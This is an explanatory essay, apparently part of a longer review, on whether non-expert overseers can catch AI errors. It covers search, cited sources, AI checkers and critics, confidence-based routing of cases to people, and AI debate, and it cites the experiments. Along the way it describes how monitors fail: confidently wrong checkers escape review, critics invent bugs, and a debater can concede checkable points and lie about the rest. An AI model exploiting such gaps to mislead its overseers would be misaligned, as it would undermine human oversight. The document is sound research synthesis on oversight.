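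Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

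These proofs cover particular security properties, not everything the libraries do. For example, one proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they run in a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time). That rules out far more failures than any practical number of tests could. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

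Someone still has to decide whether a specification describes the right behavior, and that can take both programming experience and knowledge of the application. An experienced programmer is more likely to ask what happens with several threads, while the weighbridge clerk knows that the weights are in tonnes. The clerk can help only if the specification states the assumption about units in words a non-programmer can read. If it begins "weights are in short tons", the clerk can correct it without looking at any code.

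## Can search and cited sources replace domain knowledge?

Someone who has never heard of coke can still search the web for "heating value of coke", but they have to get five things right to catch the false figure of 28.0.

| Step | In the coke example | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to check | Doubt the figure | Knowledge of fuels, or a habit of checking everything |
| Word the query | Leave "28.0" out, so as not to favour pages that contain it | Mostly verification skill, sometimes a technical term |
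| Choose a source | Prefer an official energy table to a forum post | Verification skill |
| Understand the source | Read the row for coke made from coal, not the one for petroleum coke | Knowledge of fuels |
| Compare it with the claim | Notice whether the table uses short tons or metric tonnes | Care, and a little knowledge of units |

Experiments on search usually take over some of these steps for the participants, so their results depend heavily on which steps are left.

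### Deciding to check

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Of these, 96% said they verified answers at least some of the time, most often by looking online or reviewing the chatbot's sources, but only 14 people said they always did.

Recorded behaviour suggests less checking than the survey does. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time with every chatbot tested. ChatGPT's users checked most, with about 22% hovering and 12% clicking. The two results are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check sometimes.

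Citations make an answer easier to check, but they can also make people trust it without reading the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some answers came with one or five citations, and for some participants these were random links from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant ones raised trust further. They checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. One of the people Warren's team interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

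The statistics learners who reported so few of their chatbot's errors had a textbook and a search engine available, but rarely saw a reason to use them. In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to the chatbot's design. Shorter answers made learners better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other resources more. This makes sense because a reader can find a fallacy within the answer itself, whereas recognizing a wrong definition of the median requires knowing the right one or looking it up, even if the answer is short.

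The other design expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Hedging every answer doesn't help learners decide which ones to look up, so the design may have made them more suspicious without improving their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Li and colleagues conclude that learners need a more credible signal.

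An overseer could instead check every claim, which takes no knowledge of the subject. If each check takes one minute, the overseer spends 20 minutes per false claim when 5% of claims are false, and more than three hours when 0.5% are. Twenty minutes might be reasonable for an engineering report, but few people would spend more than three hours for everyday questions.

### What people do with search results

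In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate the accuracy of AI-written answers, some with search results to check them against. The researchers used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all now old models, to write a true answer, a subtly false one and a blatantly false one to each of 54 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each participant rated nine answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for the question. A third group ran a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in, which participants could change.

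| Group | True answers | Subtle fabrications | Blatant fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Fixed search results and people's own searches both lowered the ratings of fabrications without lowering those of true answers, so search made people more discerning. The rating gap between true answers and subtle fabrications was 0.32 points without search, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Only their own searches made people rate true answers higher. The reason is unclear, since the two sets of results were equally relevant and correct equally often. Nahar's team suggest that people are wary when an AI system supplies the evidence for its own answer.

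People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings of true answers (4.32 out of 5, versus 3.91 without search). The increase in confidence for fabrications was smaller and could be due to chance.

But even with search results, the average rating for subtle fabrications stayed above the midpoint of the scale. The results included a correct answer about nine times out of ten, and participants didn't have to decide whether to search or do most of the work of wording the query. Many participants must therefore have failed to read the results closely, understand them or notice the conflict. Some probably didn't try very hard, as they were earning $3 and had no use for the answers. But effort may not be the whole explanation, because people who said they enjoy thinking gave blatant fabrications lower ratings than others did but were no better at spotting subtle ones.

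These searches also worked unusually well. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues in *Nature*, which found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. If the results repeat the false claim, an overseer who searches may be more likely to accept it than one who doesn't.

Laypeople can do well when they know which source settles the question and can understand it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People who had the full article judged 86% of all the facts correctly. Based on the share they accepted, they caught about 74% of the wrong facts and rejected about 9% of the correct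 ones, for a d′ of about 2. Engineering students had a similar d′ when judging GPT-5.1's solutions to problems from their own courses, but the participants in this study needed no background in conservation.

A second group saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. They were about as accurate overall (83%) and took 33 seconds per answer instead of 46. They may have done worse when an answer summarised several parts of the article, though that difference could be chance. (A third group, which read another AI system's explanation instead, missed more errors.)

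The articles were written for the public, and everyone knew that a fact was right if it matched the article. But someone checking a chatbot's claim about drug doses has to find the authoritative source, which may be written for pharmacists.

### Source links, explanations and contradictions

When a chatbot supplies links, the overseer doesn't have to word a query or choose among thousands of pages. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how much that helps. Their 308 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

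If siding against Theta counts as flagging its answer, the results are as follows.

| Theta's answer came with | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 |
| An explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 |

A negative d′ means that people flagged right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Links made them reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, but only raised performance from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better.

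One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When an answer was wrong, participants who opened one of its links got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may have helped less than this gap suggests. Getting people to click would also solve only part of the problem, because those who opened a link still sided with the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

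Displaying sources does very little if no one reads them. Besides their survey, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, some with source icons underneath. The icons did not clearly change how accurate people thought the answer was. People also rated right and wrong answers similarly, at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol that was five times too high.

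Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. Participants could have caught that error by dividing the two numbers, without a search engine or any knowledge of geography. They agreed with Theta 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83% of the time when a wrong explanation was consistent. The difference may partly reflect the particular questions, since only three had contradictory explanations.

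### Fact-checkers and historians

Skill at verification can help more than a doctorate in judging unfamiliar websites. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with PhDs and 25 first-year students at Stanford University do this. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred and broke away from the Academy because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples.

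All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wavered between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College. The fact-checkers usually left the College's page within about half a minute and searched for what others had written about the organisation, a technique that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Most historians stayed and read the article closely. Seven of them took its list of references, which included respected journals, as a sign of quality.

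Another task involved a website about the minimum wage that a public relations firm had set up for the restaurant and hotel industries. Every fact-checker discovered the firm, taking about three and a half minutes on average. Six historians also found it, in about six minutes. One who failed had searched for "minimum wage.com", with a space, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

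Scholarly training could even get in the way. Asked to find out who had paid for a lawsuit, one historian spent nearly three minutes reading the original court document. That is a good instinct for writing history, but the funder's name wasn't in the document.

The groups were so small that the exact differences are unreliable, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. The study also doesn't show that verification skill beats domain expertise, because historians aren't experts on paediatrics or wages. A paediatrician would probably have known the Academy already. Wineburg and McGrew cite an earlier study in which people who knew more about cars were better at detecting errors in Wikipedia articles about car engines.

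The fact-checkers' advantage should carry over to fabrications that an overseer can expose by asking where a claim comes from, such as invented references and court cases, misattributed quotations, and claims that rest on a lobby group's website. In each case the overseer can look outside the answer for an independent record. The advantage should shrink when the source is sound but reading it correctly takes knowledge of the subject, as with the two kinds of coke.

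People can also learn to verify claims more quickly than they can learn a new specialism. *Lateral reading* (2021), an article about an online college course, reports that earlier in-person lessons in fact-checkers' strategies made school and college students better at evaluating online content. But even lateral reading takes some knowledge, such as which news outlets are reliable and which have a political slant.

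### Questions that a search does not settle

Rein and colleagues (2023) designed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, to be hard to answer by searching. Experts in the relevant field got about 65% right. Skilled people from other fields, with unrestricted access to the web, got about 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

This measures answering questions, which is different from checking someone else's answers. For a rough estimate of checking ability, suppose an overseer works out an answer and flags the model's whenever the two differ. If the overseer's mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options, the non-expert would flag 78% of wrong answers and 66% of right ones (d′ of about 0.4). The expert would flag 88% of wrong answers and 35% of right ones (d′ of about 1.6).

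A real overseer could do better than this, because the model's explanation may mention a technical term that the non-expert can search for. They could also do worse, because explanations made Kim's participants more willing to accept wrong answers. Rein's team wanted questions that are hard to answer by searching, so the gap between experts and non-experts should be smaller on questions that a reference page answers directly.

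Models have since overtaken both groups on GPQA, so even an expert's disagreement is weak evidence of an error. If a model got 900 of 1,000 such questions right, the expert in this example would flag 88 of its 100 wrong answers and 315 of its right ones, so only about 22% of the flags would be correct. The expert would need to find the flaw in the model's reasoning, not just reach a different answer.

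### Which gaps search closes

Search can largely replace domain knowledge when something prompts the overseer to check and a reliable source plainly states the answer in the same terms as the claim. Such sources exist for many names, dates and quotations, and for most questions about whether a work exists. For these, a librarian may do better than a specialist who relies on memory.

Much else in a chatbot's answer is harder to check by searching. A technical explanation may combine facts from several papers, so that no single page confirms or refutes it. Two sources may appear to disagree because they define a term differently, and only someone who knows the field will see that both are right. Search also does little to help an overseer notice omissions. When the model described the tests on an array of microphones and left out the most important test, every sentence it wrote could have matched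 a source. An overseer would look for the missing test only if they already knew it should have been there.

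## Does an AI checker help an overseer who cannot judge the checker?

Suppose an AI checker reads the claim that coke gives off 28.0 million Btu per short ton and objects that this is too high because coke contains ash. The objection is correct, and an overseer who knows nothing about fuels may well accept it. But the same overseer might also have accepted an objection that the true figure, 24.8, is too low because coke is almost pure carbon. Both objections sound informed, and the overseer lacks the knowledge of fuels needed to tell which is right.

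A checker can still help if it makes different mistakes from the overseer and the model that wrote the answer, because each can then catch some of what the others miss. It can also help if its evidence is easier to assess than the original claim. A novice can compare a figure of 28.0 with a quotation from an energy table, but a remark that the figure "looks high" gives them nothing to compare it with.

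AI companies are counting on AI checkers to help human overseers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for highly capable systems in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap between system and overseer widens, so they do not intend to rely on people alone.

### Shared blind spots

An AI checker may overlook the same things as the AI it checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Anthropic's Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, including a wrong rule for leap years. For bugs that took domain knowledge to recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values.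 In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised an issue about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

The checker was therefore most reliable on bugs that an experienced programmer would find anyway. The differences between model families suggest that a second checker from another developer could help, but there were too few functions to tell how much.

Some people who have worked alongside AI reviewers think that AI and human reviewers make different mistakes. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of committee members at AAAI, a large AI conference that added AI-written reviews to its human ones for 2026. About 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, and nobody checked whether the concerns were justified.

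### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how far the mistakes of people and an AI checker differ, and used the difference. Their team at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. An AI rater and several people judged whether each sentence was accurate. The team then combined their judgments by a fixed rule:

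1. The AI rater splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict of accurate or inaccurate.
2. It repeats this 50 times. A program discards any attempt in the wrong format, which leaves about 33 on average.
3. The majority verdict becomes the AI's rating, and the share of attempts that agree with it becomes the AI's confidence.
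4. If the confidence is above 62%, the AI's rating stands. Otherwise people rate the sentence, and their majority verdict replaces the AI's.

For example, if the AI rates a sentence accurate in 30 of 33 attempts, the confidence is 91% and the AI's rating stands. If it does so in only 19, the confidence is 58% and people decide. The rule sent 280 sentences to people.

| Who decided | Correct, all 1,918 sentences | Correct, the 280 low-confidence sentences |
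|---|---|---|
| One unaided person, on average | 75.1% | – |
| Majority of unaided people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI rater, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people who saw its evidence on the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

(The paper's appendix gives the unaided majority as 84.7% on all sentences, which is still below the AI rater.)

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences where it was unsure, so having people rate those sentences corrected about 30 ratings. Showing them the AI's search results and chosen quotations corrected roughly 37 more.

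The rule can't catch errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, which leaves around 125 wrong ratings that no person looked at, or about three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best version. Agreement between attempts measures only consistency, so a checker that missed the same bug in all five attempts, as in the rate example, would count as fully confident.

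Jain's team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the benefit does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

None of this tests domain expertise. The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and the team screened them for general competence, not for subject knowledge or skill at checking facts. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels, so the results show how closely laypeople and an AI checker can match fact-checkers, who might themselves miss an error that only a specialist would notice.

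### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

Jain's team tested which kind of help worked best by showing different parts of the AI's output to separate groups of raters. On low-confidence sentences, people working alone were right 71.3% of the time when the AI had rated the sentence correctly and 61.5% of the time when it had not. Search results and quotations raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase could be due to chance.

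Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the AI was right (86%). But their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong. The reasoning and verdicts led them to make mistakes they would not have made alone, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Raters can simply copy a verdict, and reasoning makes copying it seem justified. A quotation contains no verdict, so raters have to compare it with the sentence themselves. The quotation can also be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because the AI can find a relevant page and still misinterpret it. Verdicts were especially risky here because the routing rule had selected sentences that the AI often got wrong.

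Showing the AI's confidence did not solve the problem. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than unaided people, even though its confidence on these sentences was never above 62% and a notice told raters that the verdict could be incorrect. Seeing only the verdict had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Perhaps raters took 60% to mean "probably right", but unaided people were right 67% of the time on the same sentences, so raters would have done better to trust their own judgment.

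Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The team offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unaided raters with the bonus did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, so they were probably trying harder. Raters with the bonus who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed the AI when it was wrong.

### Why the help faded with practice

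In a later round, many raters had practised on such tasks, and average accuracy without help was 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer made a clear difference to accuracy. On the low-confidence sentences, showing raters the AI's full output and its confidence reduced their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The likely reason is that the evidence spared beginners tasks that practised raters could do themselves, such as finding the right page and the relevant passage. If so, it made up for a lack of verification skill, not of domain expertise. But the AI's wrong conclusions could still mislead practised raters.

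Practice may also account for some of the apparent gain from evidence. The 91.3% comes from a round open to people who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% comes from the first round. When practised raters handled the low-confidence sentences, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

An earlier experiment found the same weakness in explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written from Wikipedia and made deliberately difficult. Some participants saw Wikipedia passages, and others saw a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

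| Help | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People were almost equally accurate overall with passages and with ChatGPT's explanations, and the explanations took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Some wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

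If the accuracies in the table held for other checkers, people would do better on average with explanations than with quotations whenever the checker was right more than about 70% of the time. Jain's checker was right on only about 60% of the sentences that went to people, which fits the finding that quotations worked better there. With a checker that is right 98% of the time, people given explanations would do better on average but would still accept about two-thirds of its errors.

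Si's team also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where its single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The explanation in favour repeated that he ranked third, and the one against gave the correct rank, fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which is right without looking up the ranking.

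### A critic that invents bugs

A checker can also raise false alarms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, now long out of date, that OpenAI trained to criticise code. OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques of the faulty code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT.

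CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their domain knowledge, such as not knowing a software library.

But CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. In one example, it made two complaints about a short encryption program. It said the program ignored a tag that reveals tampering, which is a real weakness. It also said the programmer had loaded the encryption library under a name its makers do not prefer. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is invented, but don't specify which. The complaint about the name is probably invented, since the library installs under the name the programmer used. Someone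 who doesn't know the library would see two warnings stated with equal confidence.

The team found that critiques with more claims included more real bugs but also more invented ones. This tradeoff improved when human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Their critiques were more thorough than those of unaided reviewers and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's.

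These reviewers could test a comment by running the code or consulting manuals. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution to a hard programming problem from two options and could not run any code. An early critic did not help them significantly. That may be because they could not test its comments, but McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed to spot the bugs.

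The critic also re-examined ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged an answer, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic probably helped, but the comparison overstates how much, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged. Some contractors may also have believed faults that the critic invented.

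### Is judging a criticism easier than judging the answer?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 annotators and questions too hard for most of them. On a reading test for English majors in China, the annotators got 34% right unaided. They got 67% right when they could compare two answers from a larger AI model, and 64% when they also saw two of the model's critiques of those answers. The model's own answers were right 66% of the time.

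The annotators thus matched the model but didn't clearly outperform it, and the critiques added nothing. On mathematics, they did outperform the model, scoring 69% with its answers and 70% with its critiques, compared with 63% for the model alone, but most of that gain came from comparing two worked answers.

### AI critics and professional reviewers

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The gap could mean that programmers recognise bad suggestions, or that they distrust AI reviewers.

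Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied how programmers' experience affected their responses to 54,713 AI review comments on open-source projects. The most active fifth of each project's developers resolved most of the comments, particularly those about design, while less active developers were more involved with comments about code that did not work properly. The team also read discussions of 470 unresolved comments and found that the most common reasons for not resolving them were that the suggestion was wrong or that the AI had objected to something the developers had done on purpose. Recognising a deliberate choice takes knowledge of the project that may not be visible in the code.

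However, "resolved" only means someone closed the discussion, so the study can't show whether less experienced developers accepted more bad advice. The strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included replacement code. Such code is easier to test than a general complaint, but also easier to accept without thinking.

Reading the same AI critique may also make reviewers' mistakes more alike. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used one AI critique to rate a paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper proves little, but the risk matters because a majority vote works best when people make different mistakes. Voting would have helped Jain's unaided raters less if they had all started from the same wrong verdict.

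No experiment has given novices and specialists the same mix of sound and invented criticisms. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) says researchers still need to study whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

### When a checker only moves the trust elsewhere

A checker reduces the need for domain expertise when the overseer can test its objection without knowing the subject. The objection might point to a sentence in a reliable source, a contradiction within the answer, or an input that makes a program fail. A machine-checked proof reduces the need most, since the overseer has to examine only the specification. Sending cases to people when the checker's confidence is low also helps, provided that its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong and that people do better than it does on those cases.

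An overseer who accepts an objection they cannot judge is trusting the checker instead of the system that wrote the answer. This can be sensible, as when a patient relies on a second doctor, but it depends on how reliable the checker is in that field. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, found that leading AI judges were right only about 52% of the time on answers from mental-health chatbots. A checker did better when it used features designed with domain experts, such as whether an answer was professionally appropriate. This approach still required the experts' knowledge, but for building the checker instead of reviewing every answer.

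Experts can also test a checker. A fuel engineer could mark its verdicts on 200 claims about fuels, and a novice could use the score to decide how far to rely on it for similar claims. The novice still would not know which of the checker's later verdicts were wrong. The engineer would also have to repeat the test when a new model began writing the answers, because the checker might tend to miss the new model's errors.

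## Can debate between AI systems let a non-expert pick the true answer?

An overseer who can't tell whether a checker's objection is sound could let another AI system answer it. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the overseer, called the judge, picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer they assign it, which may be right or wrong.

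*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use is structured like consultancy, because a person hears from one model and decides whether to accept its answer. But experimenters normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and a good chatbot is wrong much less often. A person who believed everything would do badly in these experiments but fairly well with a good chatbot.

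### How debate is meant to work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They are free to choose, and may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
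5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The system defending Alaska objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. Its opponent replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of passports, but can follow each step.

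The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the assumption holds, both systems do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that on some questions a compelling lie may win through a misleading argument.

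Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program H that can do only quick calculations, to show how much a judge could gain from debate in theory. Alone, the judge can settle a question q only if it can compute H(q). If an AI system supplies supporting evidence x, the judge can confirm any answer for which some convincing evidence exists, written ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent, the evidence must still convince the judge after every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With enough turns and perfect play, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomically long time.

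Suppose a system claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. It must also say how many are in each half of the range, and its opponent points to a half with a wrong count. They repeat this with that half, and after about ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge has to check that the counts add up at each step and whether that last number is prime, but doesn't have to count the primes.

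The argument about primes ends in something the judge can check, but a dispute about the world may not. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is not useful if the coin is never revealed.

### A debate about one false figure

Suppose one AI system defends the false claim that coke gives off 28.0 million Btu per short ton when burned, and another defends the correct figure of 24.8 million. The first argues that baking coal drives off everything except the carbon, which gives off about 28 million Btu per ton. The second replies that baking also leaves behind ash, which makes up about a tenth of coke's weight and doesn't burn.

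A judge who knows nothing about fuels can already use this exchange to assess the two figures. Both systems accept the figure for pure carbon, and a tenth less than 28 is about 25. If coke really contains that much ash, 28.0 must be wrong and 24.8 is plausible. The judge has also learned the fuel engineer's reason for doubting the figure.

But the judge can't tell how much ash there is. The system defending 28.0 might falsely claim that ironmakers wash their coal so thoroughly that less than 1% of the coke is ash, which sounds as well informed as the truth. The opponent can reply that washing removes only part of the ash, but further turns may produce more claims like these. A skilled liar would concede whatever the judge can check and argue only about the rest.

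The judge may then choose based on which system sounded more confident or spoke last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that when debaters take turns, the one who goes second has a significant advantage. Many experiments therefore have both systems write each round at the same time.

The argument could end quickly if a debater quoted an official energy table and the judge could confirm the quotation was genuine. The debaters would then have helped mainly by finding the evidence.

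### Experiments with a hidden text

Most of the early experiments also tested whether debate helps find evidence. Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The program recognised 59.4% of the digits when it was shown six random pixels from each picture. In the debates, two systems that could see the whole picture named different digits and took turns revealing pixels, six in total. The program then chose the honest system's digit 88.9% of the time. The dishonest system could choose misleading pixels, but it could not lie about what a pixel looked like.

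Later researchers used a set of hard comprehension questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. In Parrish and colleagues (2022), debates of only one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) reported better results. The human debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, and the judge could ask questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

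Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and again hid a text from the judge. People judging these debates reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Guessing would have given 50%.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were weaker AI models that could see the whole problem, so the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. Debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer alone, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the hidden-text experiments.

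A judge who hasn't seen a story lacks information, but can understand the sentence that answers the question when a debater quotes it. A judge without domain expertise may have every relevant document and still not know what follows from them. For example, if two specialists disagree about whether a flaw in a clinical trial undermines its result, the trial report may contain no sentence that settles the matter.

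Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which they take as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from delivering evidence rather than helping judges weigh it. Irving and colleagues had openly proposed testing debaters that knew more as a substitute for debaters that reasoned better, because they had no AI systems that could think better than people about most subjects.

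### Debates about unfamiliar science

The best test so far with people who lacked domain knowledge is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, including controlled nuclear fusion, black-hole images and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. They told their 507 participants, who were members of the public, not to look anything up.

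Participants first said which of two statements seemed true and how confident they were. Some then read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three rounds of up to 100 words per debater. Others questioned a single consultant, also Claude Opus 4.5, which defended either the true or the false statement. Participants then chose again, except for one group that read a debate and then answered a related question on the same topic.

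| | Debate, same question | Debate, related question | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 89 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 50.6% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 53 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 57 | 73 |

The improvement with debate on the same question is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). However, the debate group started below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The two groups' final accuracies differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance with so few people.

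Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes, but far fewer people abandoned a correct answer after reading a debate. Of the 38 people who were right before reading a debate, 4 switched to the false statement, while 19 of the 54 who were wrong switched to the true one. In consultancy, 18 of the 41 who were right abandoned the true statement, and 16 of the 39 who were wrong adopted it. A group that started at 50% correct and switched at the same rates as the debate group would have finished at about 62%.

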